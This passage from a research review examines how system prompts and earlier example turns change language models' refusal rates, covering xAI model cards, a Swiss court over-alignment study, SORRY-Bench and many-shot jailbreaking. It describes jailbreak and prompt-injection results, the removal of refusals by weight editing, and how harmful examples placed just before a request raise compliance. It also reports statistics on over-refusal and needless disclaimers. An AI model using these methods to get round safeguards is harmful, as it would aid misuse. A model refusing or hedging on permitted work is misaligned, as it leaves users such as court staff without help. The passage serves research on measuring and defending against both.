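xAI writes that including the policy "greatly reduces response rate on harmful queries", but the card has only one set of rates, apparently with the policy in place. Nobody outside the company can tell from it whether the policy cut compliance from 50% or from 3%. xAI also uses filters that block some requests before they reach the model, and the card doesn't separate their effect from that of the policy.

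xAI's explanation is that Grok 4 reasons explicitly over the policy before answering. The company says this lets the model refuse far more harmful requests and makes its refusals more precise, because it declines only when the harmful intent is clear. Greater precision would mean fewer refusals of harmless requests, but the model card includes no test on such requests.

Grok 4 Fast, a later model, allows a partial check because it can run with or without reasoning. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports results for both settings, again with a policy in the system prompt. The table compares these results with those for Grok 4 and Grok 4.20, a 2026 model. AgentHarm tests models on malicious tasks that take several steps and involve tools. AgentDojo measures how often instructions planted in the material a model is working with divert it to a malicious task. All figures are percentages,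 and lower is safer.

| Test | Grok 4 | Grok 4 Fast, reasoning | Grok 4 Fast, no reasoning | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| With a jailbreak in the user's message | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| With a jailbreak in the system prompt | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| AgentHarm | 14 | 8 | 10 | 30 |
| AgentDojo | 2 | 0 | 3 | 33 |

Grok 4 Fast refused almost everything even when it wrote no reasoning, so a model evidently doesn't need to reason at length over a policy to refuse harmful requests. However, its scores with and without reasoning are both so close to zero that the test can't show whether reasoning helps.

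A test of honesty allows a better comparison, because it is the only test for which these cards give rates with and without an instruction. xAI added a short passage to Grok 4 Fast's system prompt telling it to answer truthfully and not to mislead the user. On questions that put the model under pressure to lie, dishonest answers fell by more than half with reasoning (from 47% to 21%), but only by about a seventh without reasoning (from 63% to 54%). This supports xAI's view that reasoning makes a written rule more effective, though a rule about refusals may not work the same way as one about lying.

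### Moving the policy into training

By April 2026, xAI was teaching the refusal policy through training. Its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning on examples in which the model reasons about the policy, followed by reinforcement learning on harmful and benign requests. xAI likens the first step to deliberative alignment (Guan et al., 2024). The aim is for the model to recall the rules without having them in the prompt. The benign requests are meant to improve the boundary between what the model refuses and what it answers.

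Grok 4.20 did as well as its predecessors on direct requests. It did worse on the two agentic tests, with AgentHarm rising from 14% for Grok 4 to 30% and AgentDojo from 2% to 33%. According to Grok 4's card, the system prompt improved both results for that model, while Grok 4.20's card doesn't mention a policy prompt. The lack of such a prompt may therefore explain part of the rise. But the two models also differ in training and abilities, and only a test of Grok 4.20 with the old policy added back could separate these causes.

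### Telling a model that it works for a court

The Swiss Federal Supreme Court runs language models on its own computers to draft translations and summaries. Its criminal cases contain material that safety training teaches models to avoid. Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, built a test from 100 passages in the court's public rulings, chosen for their severity. Most describe sexual offences, including offences against children. The researchers produced each passage in German, French, Italian and English and combined the versions with translation and summarisation instructions to make 5,200 requests.

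Three judge models identified refusals and disclaimers by majority vote. A refusal meant declining the task because of the content, and a disclaimer meant doing the task but adding a warning about the material. Court staff find such warnings distracting and may take them as an attempt to influence their view of a case. Without a system prompt, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B refused 7.2% of the summaries and 6.4% of the translations, and it added disclaimers to 3.7% and 9.4%, respectively. Qwen3-32B did neither, while Gemma 4 31B almost never refused but added disclaimers to 26.5% of its translations. A test that counted only refusals would show almost no difference between those last two models.

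Wuhrmann and colleagues then tried to change Llama's behaviour with system prompts of increasing detail:

| System prompt | Content | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| None | Empty | – |
| Generic | Calls the model a helpful assistant | English |
| Short | One sentence identifying the model as an assistant at the court | All four |
| Detailed | Adds the tasks and asks for precise, neutral and faithful work | All four |
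| Authorisation | Adds that violent or explicit material is a legitimate part of the work, and tells the model to reproduce it without refusing or adding warnings | All four |

The short prompt only gives the model a role, and the longer ones add task instructions to the same role. The researchers ran each version once on 500 requests, half of which had previously received a refusal or disclaimer from Llama.

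The one-sentence court identification halved the refusal rate and also reduced disclaimers. The authorisation prompt contains the same identification and openly forbids refusing, but it mainly suppressed disclaimers and lowered refusals only moderately. The researchers chart the rates with 95% bootstrap confidence intervals, which they calculate by resampling the data many times. They caution that some effects appear significant but need a larger analysis to confirm them.

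Chance could account for some of the halving, because Llama doesn't respond the same way every time. In the main benchmark, Wuhrmann and colleagues ran every request three times on five models. In 81.1% of cases the model never refused or added a disclaimer. It did so once in 8.2% of cases, twice in 4.7% and all three times in 6.0%. From these figures, the chance that a request which drew a reaction on one run also drew one on another run is

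(2 × 4.7 + 6 × 6.0) / (2 × 8.2 + 4 × 4.7 + 6 × 6.0) ≈ 0.64.

If a researcher picks requests because they drew a reaction once, about a third of those reactions will disappear on the next run even if the prompt stays the same. Using the selection runs as the baseline would therefore exaggerate the benefit of every system prompt. A fresh baseline run would avoid this. The comparison between the short and authorisation prompts is unaffected either way, because both were tested on the same requests after selection.

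### Matching the language

Refusals fell further when the system prompt was in the same language as the user's instruction. The effect on disclaimers was less clear.

The full benchmark, which used no system prompt, showed a second language effect. Writing the translation instruction in the language of the source text, rather than the target language, multiplied the odds of a refusal by about 1.6 for Llama and 2.6 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Wuhrmann and colleagues call this their cleanest near-causal result because the passage itself stayed the same. The two findings suggest that someone who wants a German ruling translated into French should write both the instruction and the system prompt in French.

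The output language mattered more than either. Llama refused 13.6% of translations into French and 1.9% of translations into German. The researchers attribute this to safety training that covers some languages more thoroughly than others. That explanation fits the variation between models in which language drew the most refusals. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, refused most often when translating into Italian.

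### When a court's name raises refusals

A different experiment with Swiss rulings had the opposite result. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, published in October 2026, tested four small models on 1,652 paragraphs of case facts in three languages, with and without a prefix that mentions the supreme court. The prefix raised Llama 3.1 8B's overall refusal rate from 19.0% to 40.3%. In English the rate rose from 18.8% to 69.0%, but in German only from 25.6% to 28.5%. Apertus 8B hardly ever refused without the prefix, but adding it raised the model's refusal rate in French from 1.1% to 19.3%. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 refused almost nothing in either condition.

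The two experiments used different models, wording and passages, and any of these could explain why naming the court helped in one and hurt in the other. The larger Llama may be better at working out that court staff have good reason to handle such material. The results show that stating a legitimate purpose does not always reduce refusals, so a deployer has to test the exact prompt on the exact model, in every language that staff will use.

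Explicit authorisation also increased refusals in a study of cybersecurity work cited in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More* (2026), a June paper with nearly the same title. This may be because the permission itself contains words that trigger refusals. The Swiss authorisation prompt includes a warning about "explicit, violent, or otherwise disturbing material" and a mention of refusing, while the short prompt has neither. A prompt that discusses violence could activate some of the refusal triggers that Xue and colleagues described. Another possibility is that people who want harmful answers often claim to have authorisation, and models have learned from such examples to discount the claim. The court experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

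### How a "helpful" prompt can lower compliance

An older result is just as hard to predict from the wording of the prompt. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) includes an appendix in which five models were given 440 potentially unsafe requests under several settings. One system prompt emphasised both safety and helpfulness, and another only helpfulness. In a separate test, the researchers removed the chat template's control tokens. The table gives compliance rates in per cent.

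| Model | No system prompt | "Safe" prompt | "Helpful" prompt | Template tokens removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 22 | 9 | 11 | 22 |
| Llama-3-70B | 35 | 19 | 34 | 33 |
| Llama-2-7B | 14 | 2 | 10 | 44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 12 | 4 | 7 | 28 |
| Gemma-7B | 18 | 11 | 15 | 26 |

The "safe" prompt lowered compliance by 8 to 16 percentage points, and the "helpful" prompt lowered it by 2 to 11. Some of the smaller drops may be due to chance, since two points is only about nine requests. But Llama-3-8B's drop of 11 points, or nearly 50 requests, is too large to be chance, and compliance fell in all five models.

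Xie and colleagues don't explain why a request for helpfulness would produce more refusals. Part of the reason may be that these models saw many system prompts during safety training, so any familiar-looking prompt makes the input more like the examples from which they learned to refuse. The effect of the template tokens seems to support this, because removing them raised compliance sharply in both Llama 2 models. But familiarity of format can't be the whole explanation, because the two effects differed across models. Llama-3-8B responded most to the helpful prompt and not at all to the missing tokens, whereas Llama-2-7B responded strongly to the missing tokens and only mildly to the helpful prompt.

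The assistant role may matter more than the instruction to be helpful. A prompt that asks for helpfulness normally also casts the model as an assistant, and developers train their assistants to be helpful and harmless together, so mentioning helpfulness could also bring out harmlessness. Mou and colleagues proposed something similar for the role-oriented prompts in SG-Bench. A direct test would compare "be helpful" with and without the word "assistant", and also try a neutral system prompt of the same length.

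Lower compliance on this benchmark also may not always mean greater safety. The 44 categories include requests for legal advice and for the promotion of religious beliefs, which the 56 models in the main study answered most of the time. A prompt that makes a model stop giving legal advice lowers its compliance rate, but many users would call that over-refusal.

### What safety prompts cost

Several studies from 2026 have directly measured how system prompts affect refusals of harmless requests. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested attacks in which a model has to piece together harmful information from a long text. A system prompt about safety made all three tested models substantially safer against these attacks. On 100 sensitive but harmless queries, sent at three text lengths, the prompt raised the rate of complete refusals from 2.3% to 13.3% for GPT-5.2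 and from 4.7% to 11.7% for GPT-OSS-20B. GPT-5.2 over-refused less often than GPT-OSS-20B without the prompt but more often with it, so a ranking made without a system prompt would have misled anyone who planned to use one.

Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Please refuse to answer me!*, wrote four system prompts for Qwen3-8B, ranging from one that put helpfulness first to one that demanded a refusal. On three sets of harmless requests that sound alarming, the prompts that emphasised safety increased over-refusal. The model did not always refuse, even when the prompt demanded it.

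The same paper tests a prompt that Ruchira Ray and Ruchi Bhalani designed in 2024 to reduce over-refusal. Averaged over the three sets, it raised the over-refusal rate from 32.6% to 46.4% for Llama 3 8B and from 14.8% to 22.7% for Qwen3-8B. Gemma 2 9B's rate fell slightly, from 41.2% to 39.9%. All three models already refused more than 99% of plain harmful requests, and the prompt changed that by less than a percentage point, so Llama and Qwen over-refused more with almost no added protection. Like the court's authorisation prompt, this one told models to avoid needless refusals but didn't reliably prevent them.

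Qi and colleagues' method, AdaCD, computes the model's next-token probabilities with and without the extreme prompt, which demands a refusal, and uses the difference to identify refusal tokens. If the model's first choice is the same both times and it is nearly as confident without the prompt, the request is probably harmful, and AdaCD makes refusal tokens more likely. Otherwise, it makes them less likely. Averaged over the three models, over-refusal fell by 10.35 points, while refusals of harmful requests rose by 0.13.

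This suggests that how much a safety prompt changes the model's response to a request helps show whether the request is harmful, and that adding the prompt alone doesn't make use of this information. But the test used plain harmful requests, so the result is little evidence about jailbreaks. The method also needs access to the model's probabilities, which a company that rents a model over the internet often doesn't have.

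### More refusals or better judgment?

A prompt that makes a model refuse more harmful requests might help the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or it might make the model more likely to refuse both. Psychologists separate these effects with signal detection theory, which Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) applied to 13 models and 72 system prompts in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*.

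Let *H* be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and *F* the share of harmless requests that it refuses. The function *z* converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so that *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. Two quantities then summarise the model's behaviour:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Discriminability is high when the model refuses harmful requests much more often than harmless ones. The criterion measures how much it takes to make the model refuse, so a lower criterion means the model refuses more requests of both kinds.

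Gupta and Tanwisuth wrote system prompts with eight different priorities, including answering directly, refusing unsafe requests and asking for clarification. Discriminability depended mainly on the model, and the prompts had only small and inconsistent effects on it. They affected the criterion much more. It averaged 0.553 with prompts that prioritised answering and 0.302 with prompts that prioritised refusing, and it was lower with the refusal prompts in all 13 models. More specific instructions also lowered the criterion, from 0.506 for vague prompts to 0.363 for prompts with concrete conditions and a fallback rule, but did not significantly change discriminability.

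For a model with the average discriminability of about 2.37, changing the criterion from 0.553 to 0.302 would raise refusals of harmful requests from 74% to 81% and refusals of harmless ones from 4% to 7%. A deployer can edit the prompt to make the model refuse more or less often, but this will rarely make it better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

The same shift adds more refusals of harmless requests in a model that already over-refuses. If a model refuses 40% of a set of harmless requests, an equal change in the criterion takes it to about 50%. Audio models are in this position. In *AOR-Bench*, Yang, Chun and colleagues (2026) combined alarming speech with background noise that makes it innocent, such as the sounds of a game. Twelve models refused between 17.8% and 66.2% of these harmless recordings, and the researchers list sensitivity to system prompts among their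 main findings.

The signal detection figures are best treated as approximate. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, first judged every response without being shown the request, and one human checker agreed with the final labels on only 68.6% of a sample of 105. The analysis also counts safe partial help as a failure to refuse. The ten open models answered 850 requests under each prompt, but the three leading commercial ones, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered only 28 to 30. However, the larger effect on the criterion persisted when Gupta and Tanwisuth restricted the analysis to the ten open models and to requests that all 13 had answered.

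### Can a prompt replace safety training?

*PsychoSafe* (2026) compared fine-tuning with system prompting on XSTest. It fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to refuse in a psychologically informed way and, separately, gave the original model a system prompt meant to do the same.

The prompt raised the original model's refusals of unsafe requests from 59.0% to 78.5%, the largest gain in the comparison, but it also raised over-refusal from 13.2% to 24.0%. The criterion fell from about 0.44 to −0.04, while discriminability rose from 1.34 to 1.50. With only 450 requests, the rise in discriminability could be due to chance. The prompt mostly made the model more likely to refuse in general, as Gupta and Tanwisuth's results would predict.

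The fine-tuned model over-refused only 3.6% to 9.2% of the time, depending on the system prompt. Training can therefore reduce needless refusals, which this prompt couldn't do. However, fine-tuning added fewer refusals of unsafe requests than the prompt did.

In the court study, Wuhrmann and colleagues tried to reduce refusals with both system prompts and abliteration, which edits a model's weights to remove the internal pattern associated with refusing. Abliteration cut Llama's refusals on the court benchmark from 6.8% to zero, whereas the most effective prompt only halved them, on a different sample. But the edited model also complied with 55.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, up from 14.5%. The researchers report no HarmBench result for the court prompts, so it isn't known whether a job description also makes a model more willing to help with real crimes.

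None of these experiments tests a policy prompt on a model with no safety training. xAI describes Grok 4's prompt as an addition to training. The older results also suggest that a short safety prompt isn't enough by itself, since Llama-3-70B still complied with 19% of the SORRY-Bench requests when it had one. One practical advantage of a prompt is that a developer can change it in minutes. Outsiders can also read it if the company publishes it, and a court and a children's app can use different ones. But a prompt works only while it stays in place and nothing later in the input overrides it.

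### What a deployer can undo

Anyone who runs an open model such as Llama can delete the system prompt, but a company that sells access to a model can prevent this. xAI puts a fixed safety prompt before every conversation with Grok 4 Fast and adds the customer's own system prompt after it. xAI trained the model to obey the customer's instructions only if they don't violate the safety policy, so customers can add restrictions, such as a ban on adult content, but aren't supposed to be able to remove any.

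This arrangement also affects safety testing. A researcher who sends Grok 4 Fast a harmful request through xAI's interface may not know that a refusal policy precedes it. The resulting compliance rate reflects both the model and the policy, so it can't be compared directly with the rate for an open model that received no system prompt.

Training a model to follow its system prompt closely can make it more likely to help with misuse when the prompt encourages it. xAI reports this effect in Grok 4.20, which it tested with an automated tool that builds detailed scenarios to pressure models into helping with misuse. In scenarios where the model acted as an agent, Grok 4 cooperated in 16% of cases and Grok 4.20 in 18%. When the system prompt encouraged the misuse, Grok 4 stayed at 16%, but Grok 4.20 rose to 32%. xAI attributes the increase to the newer model's better instruction following.

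The same card reports that Grok 4.20 answered 0% of harmful requests with a jailbreak in the system prompt. That test uses single requests with fixed jailbreak wordings, while the other test uses longer scenarios written to tempt the model. The longer scenarios show that the system prompt can be used against the model's safety training, which a buyer who saw only the 0% result would miss.

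## Helpful and harmful examples placed before a request

Worked examples can also change how often a model refuses, but SG-Bench did not establish whether ordinary, harmless ones weaken refusals. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, examined this by mixing two kinds of example in the same conversation: harmless examples, in which the assistant answers an ordinary request, and harmful examples, in which it answers a harmful request. Because the assistant complies in both, comparing their effects shows whether a model picks up a general habit of complying or responds to the content of the requests.

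### The experiment

Dai and Patel presented the examples as earlier turns of a conversation, followed by a harmful test request. They took 1,404 test requests from three public collections, HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and WildGuardTest, and sent each request twice with different random examples, giving 2,808 responses per condition. With no examples, GPT-OSS-20B complied with 10.3% of the requests, OLMo-3.1-32B with 15.7%, Gemma-4-31B with 22.4% and Llama-3.1-8B with 33.8%.

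The harmful examples came from a pool of 1,492 requests. In the main experiments, the harmless ones came from UltraChat, a collection of general conversations. A version of GPT-OSS-20B wrote the answers in both kinds of example. Its usual refusals had been removed by abliteration, the editing method that eliminated Llama's refusals in the Swiss court study. This model's answers may differ in style or quality from those of an ordinary assistant, and the experiment can't show whether other answers would have had the same effect.

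One open classifier, WildGuard, labelled every response. Dai and Patel specified that the request was harmful and used WildGuard only to classify whether the response was a refusal. Everything else counted as compliance, including an evasive answer or a sensible reply to one of SORRY-Bench's requests for legal advice. Such errors would mostly cancel out in comparisons between conditions, unless the examples also changed the wording of a model's refusals, as they did in some models.

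### Three hypotheses

Dai and Patel set out three hypotheses about which features of the examples determine compliance.

| Hypothesis | What determines compliance | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Total count | The number of examples of either kind | Swapping harmless examples for harmful ones changes nothing |
| Harmful count | The number of harmful examples | Adding harmless examples changes nothing |
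| Joint count | Both numbers | Adding harmless examples raises compliance (amplification) or lowers it (dilution) |

To test the total-count hypothesis, the researchers used 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 examples and made none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of them harmful. In Llama, OLMo and Gemma, compliance generally rose with the harmful share. Chi-squared tests, which measure how often chance alone would produce differences this large, rejected the hypothesis for these three models at every total.

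The pattern held when Dai and Patel replaced UltraChat with harmless but alarming-sounding requests from OR-Bench, apart from one inconclusive result for OLMo with only four examples. It also held with harmless versions of the harmful requests that kept the sentence structure but changed the aim, for example from building a weapon to building a computer. These three models evidently respond to whether the earlier requests were harmful, and not just to their topic or style.

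The evidence for GPT-OSS-20B doesn't fully support the paper's conclusion that all four models distinguish the two kinds of example. With UltraChat, the test rejected the total-count hypothesis at four of the six totals. With the rewrites, which Dai and Patel matched more closely in length to the harmful examples, it didn't reject the hypothesis at any total. The differences with UltraChat could therefore come from the length or style of the examples. They were also small, because this model's compliance stayed low throughout.

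Length may also explain why, in the OLMo results, the evidence that the share of harmful examples mattered grew stronger up to 64 examples but became much weaker at 128. Each example could run to 2,000 characters, so 128 of them could fill about 64,000 tokens, at the usual rate of four characters per token. Ettinger and colleagues extended Olmo 3 to handle about 65,000 tokens. If OLMo 3.1 has the same limit, the longest conversations came close to it. With the rewrites, which Dai and Patel cut to 1,500 characters, the evidence kept growing stronger up to 128 examples.

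### What harmless examples add

To choose between the harmful-count and joint-count hypotheses, Dai and Patel fixed the number of harmful examples at 8, 16 or 32 and added harmless ones. They then fitted a logistic regression to about 42,000 responses from each model. If *P* is the probability of complying, *n* the number of harmful examples and *m* the number of harmless ones, the model is

log [*P* / (1 − *P*)] = β₀ + β₁ log(*n* + 1) + β₂ log(*m* + 1).

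The left side is the logarithm of the odds of complying. The coefficient β₂ measures the effect of harmless examples when the number of harmful ones stays the same. A value of zero supports the harmful-count hypothesis, a positive value means amplification, and a negative value means dilution.

| Model | β₂ | *p*-value | Effect of 31 harmless examples on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.201 | Below 0.001 | × 0.50 |
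| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.178 | Below 0.001 | × 0.54 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | −0.012 | 0.11 | × 0.96 (not significant) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.032 | 0.011 | × 1.12 |

The last column follows from the formula, assuming natural logarithms. With 31 harmless examples, log(*m* + 1) is log 32, or about 3.47. Multiplying by Gemma's coefficient gives −0.70, and *e* to the power −0.70 is about 0.50, so the odds of compliance halve. A request that Gemma would have answered 50% of the time has odds of 1 to 1, and halving them gives 1 to 2, or a compliance rate of about 33%.

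The first few harmless examples matter most. Going from none to one multiplies Gemma's odds by about 0.87, the same effect as going from 31 to 63. For GPT-OSS-20B, 31 harmless examples would raise a 10% compliance rate to only about 11%. The test can detect such a small change because it uses so many responses.

Dai and Patel suggest that ordinary helpful exchanges reinforce the persona of a helpful and harmless assistant. They placed the harmless examples first, so adding more didn't move the harmful ones away from the test request. But it did make the conversation longer, and they didn't test the same amount of neutral text, so some of the dilution could come from length alone.

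In Llama, diluting the harmful examples with harmless ones more than cancelled their effect. After 48 harmless examples followed by 16 harmful ones, the model complied 10.5 percentage points less often than it did with no examples. A compliance rate measured on plain requests can therefore overstate or understate the risk, depending on the conversation.

Dai and Patel suggest that harmless examples might work as a defence. They tested only harmful requests, so the effect on over-refusal is unknown. A model seems unlikely to start refusing ordinary questions after a run of answered ones. But harmless examples may work like the system prompts in Gupta and Tanwisuth's study, which mostly changed how readily a model refused.

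### Preference optimisation changes the effect

Dai and Patel repeated the experiment on OLMo-3.1-32B after each stage of post-training. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), β₂ was +0.092 (*p* far below 0.001), which means that 31 harmless examples would raise a 50% compliance rate to about 58%. It was −0.011 after direct preference optimisation (DPO) and −0.012 after reinforcement learning, and neither value differs significantly from zero.

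An SFT model that had just answered several ordinary questions became more willing to answer a harmful one, and this tendency was undetectable after DPO. Dai and Patel describe preference optimisation as the critical stage, but they also write, more cautiously, that it "coincides with" the change and that the internal cause is still unknown.

On plain requests, DPO reversed part of the safety gain from SFT in the smaller Olmo 3 that Latif and colleagues tested. It raised the unsafe rate of the version that answers directly to 5.3% on SORRY-Bench and 8.9% on AILuminate. In the version that writes reasoning traces, the rate rose from 8.9% to 12.2% on SORRY-Bench and from 13.8% to 18.2% on AILuminate. A developer who checked only plain requests might conclude that DPO had damaged the model's safety and miss the protection it seems to provide in longer conversations. But the two findings come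 from models of different sizes, and no published test has measured both effects in the same model.

It is also unclear whether the protection comes from DPO itself or from the data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) lists three parts of Olmo 3's preference data. In 125,000 pairs, the preferred answer came from a large Qwen model and the rejected one from a small Qwen model. A GPT model judged another 125,000 pairs, and the last 10,000 involved multi-turn conversations. Perhaps the multi-turn pairs taught the model to judge a new request separately from earlier ones, but they make up only about 4% of the data.

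The same paper gives a reason to doubt that DPO makes models less sensitive to context in general. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the rate of sycophantic agreement (going along with the user's stated opinion) more than doubled after DPO and stayed high after reinforcement learning. Training on the large-versus-small pairs alone produced more sycophancy than training on the GPT-judged pairs alone. Repeating Dai and Patel's experiment after training on each set of pairs separately would show which data caused the effect they found. A similar comparison in another model family is also needed, because everything known about this effect comes from OLMo.

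### The order of the examples

In the experiments described so far, the harmful examples came last. Dai and Patel also tried other arrangements of 64 examples, half of them harmful. Compliance was highest when the harmful examples came immediately before the test request and lowest when they came first or in the middle. Alternating and random orders gave intermediate rates. Putting the harmful examples last rather than first raised compliance by about 35 percentage points for Gemma, 19 for Llama and 13 for OLMo. GPT-OSS-20B's rates differed by only one or two points across the arrangements.

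When 16 of the 64 examples were harmful, Gemma complied with 51.1% of requests if the harmful examples came last, more than double its 22.4% rate with no examples. In the other arrangements it complied with between 22% and 32%, so the same harmful examples had almost no effect in some positions. When 48 of the 64 were harmful, alternating them with the harmless ones produced slightly more compliance than putting them last (72.5% compared with 68.3%), probably because some harmful examples were near the test request either way.

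Small differences between conditions may not be reliable. Gemma's rate in one condition is 51.1%, but another part of the paper implies at least 56% for what appears to be the same condition. Chance would not normally produce a gap this large with 2,808 responses, so something else must have varied between the runs. The gap is still far too small to explain the 35-point order effect.

Because of the order effect, the arrangement Dai and Patel used for their main results tends to produce high compliance. Someone who tests a model with harmful examples early in the conversation could get a much lower compliance rate and wrongly conclude that the model is resistant to them. In ordinary use, the finding suggests that a model's recent turns affect its behavior more than its earlier ones.

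### Copying a format without complying

A model can copy the form of earlier answers without complying with the request. To separate the two, Dai and Patel began every example answer with either the neutral word "Answer:" or "Sure I can help with that!". They then measured how often each model opened its response to the test request the same way, and whether it complied.

Llama copied the neutral opening in 86% to 92% of its responses, whatever the share of harmful examples, but its compliance rate ranged from 10.5 points below the no-example rate to 17.0 points above it. When half of the examples were harmful, 86.9% of Llama's refusals began with the neutral opening if the examples used it. If the examples used the offer of help instead, 51.5% of its refusals began with that offer and then declined.

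This complicates the finding by Qi and colleagues that refusals depend heavily on the first few tokens. When Dai and Patel opened the example answers with the offer of help, Llama and OLMo complied 9 to 16 points more often. But Llama often refused even after a friendly opening, so the opening words alone don't determine whether a model complies.

Gemma, by contrast, used the offer of help in 52.1% of the responses in which it complied but in only 0.1% of its refusals. Dai and Patel interpret this as a refusal mechanism that overrides everything the examples taught, including format. An equally simple explanation is that Gemma learned a standard wording for refusals that leaves no room for another opening. The offer of help also lowered Gemma's compliance by 19 to 23 points. It may have made the examples look more like a jailbreak attempt or less like the answers Gemma normally writes.

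### Examples as evidence

Many researchers explain the effect of examples with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposed that a model uses the examples in a prompt to infer a hidden concept they share. In pretraining, such a concept might be a document's topic or style, which helps the model predict the text that comes next.

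Applied to refusals, the idea involves two descriptions of the assistant in the conversation. Under *A*, the assistant answers everything. Under *R*, it answers harmless requests and refuses harmful ones. Bayes' theorem says that

log [P(*A* | examples) / P(*R* | examples)] = log [P(*A*) / P(*R*)] + Σᵢ log [P(exampleᵢ | *A*) / P(exampleᵢ | *R*)].

The first term on the right is the prior, which measures how much more probability the model gives one description than the other before any examples. Each example then adds or subtracts evidence. An answered harmful request is much more likely under *A* than under *R*, so it adds evidence for *A*. An answered harmless request is equally likely under both, so it adds log 1, which is zero.

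This simple version predicts the harmful-count result, which Dai and Patel found in the finished OLMo. It can explain dilution in Llama and Gemma only if the descriptions include the requests as well as the answers. If a conversation in which the assistant answers everything usually contains many harmful requests, a harmless request is evidence for *R*. Explaining amplification after SFT requires another possible assistant that refuses too much and becomes less likely with each helpful answer.

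The flexibility is a weakness, because descriptions chosen after the fact can explain a positive, negative or zero coefficient. To test the account, a researcher would have to choose the descriptions before seeing the results and use them to make predictions.

The training-stage result fits the account better when we separate the prior from the evidence. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, trained small models on artificial data and then tried to suppress some of the patterns the models had learned. Limited SFT mainly changed the prior. DPO also changed the probabilities that the models assigned to examples of each pattern, which determine how much evidence an example provides. If the same happened in OLMo, SFT would have made the model less inclined to answer harmful requests, but harmless examples would still have been evidence for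 general compliance. DPO would have made those examples much weaker evidence. But the artificial task was far simpler than learning to refuse, so this is only a possible explanation.

### Where the Bayesian account breaks down

Rearranging the examples changed Gemma's compliance by 35 points, which contradicts the simple version of the account. If the model treats the examples as exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, then under Bayes' theorem the evidence from each example should add up to the same total in any order.

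Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a related requirement of Bayesian learning. A model's predictions should stay the same on average after it invents further data points, because invented data contain no new information. Models including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 violated this requirement in some experiments with simple artificial data, especially over longer sequences. Falck and colleagues concluded that learning from examples isn't Bayesian.

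One way to fix the Bayesian account is to give older evidence less weight. In *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025) gave three families of small models a series of dice rolls or random numbers whose underlying odds changed halfway through. The models' predictions fitted a rule that multiplies the accumulated evidence by a discount factor below 1 each time a new observation arrives. Instruction-tuned versions discounted old evidence more strongly than base versions.

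The table uses invented numbers to illustrate how much of the order effect this could explain. It assumes that each new example reduces the weight of all earlier ones by 5%, and that a single example just before the test request has a weight of 1. It gives the combined weight of 32 harmful examples among 64.

| Position of the harmful examples | Combined weight | Compliance in Dai and Patel's experiment |
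|---|---|---|
| Last | 16.1 | Highest |
| Alternating | 9.4 | Intermediate |
| Middle | 7.1 | Low |
| First | 3.1 | Low |

The discount ranks the arrangements in roughly the right order, but it predicts clearly more compliance with the harmful examples in the middle than at the start. Dai and Patel found almost no difference between the two. A much faster discount would make the two predictions nearly equal, but then only the last few examples would have any influence, and adding more harmful examples would soon make no difference. The real effect probably involves more than earlier examples steadily losing influence.

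In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) found similar partial agreement with Bayes' theorem in experiments with coin flips. Models updated their predictions in broadly the right way, and most errors came from poor starting assumptions. The observed flips also outweighed an explicit instruction about the coin's bias, which raises the question of whether examples can outweigh a system prompt too.

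*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), a later study of seven open models, found larger errors in how the models updated their estimates. The models received one flip per turn. Their estimates usually moved in the right direction but by the wrong amount, with smaller models often changing too little and larger ones too much. Smaller models could also give visibly different estimates when the same flips arrived together in one message. Dai and Patel presented their examples as separate turns, so a product that puts its examples together in the system prompt might get different results.

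These coin and dice experiments also bear on Mou and colleagues' explanation that complicated prompts draw attention away from the harmful request. Gupta and colleagues found that how much attention a model gave to the evidence had a negligible effect on how well it updated. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found that Llama-3.1-8B updated more accurately when it gave more attention to past evidence, with a strong correlation of −0.85 between attention and error. Neither study tested refusals, and whether attention explains them remains unsettled.

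### How compliance grows with harmful examples

In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues filled long prompts with hundreds of examples of unwanted behaviour, which first drew wide attention to the influence of harmful examples. The effect grew with the number of examples, following a power law, and appeared in the most widely used commercial models of the time. Longer context windows had made the attack possible, since earlier models couldn't take in so much text.

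The Bayesian account can describe this growth. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, showed Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 example answers to yes-or-no questions, all consistent with a persona such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. They modelled the log-odds that the model would answer in the same persona as

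*b* + γ*n*^(1−α),

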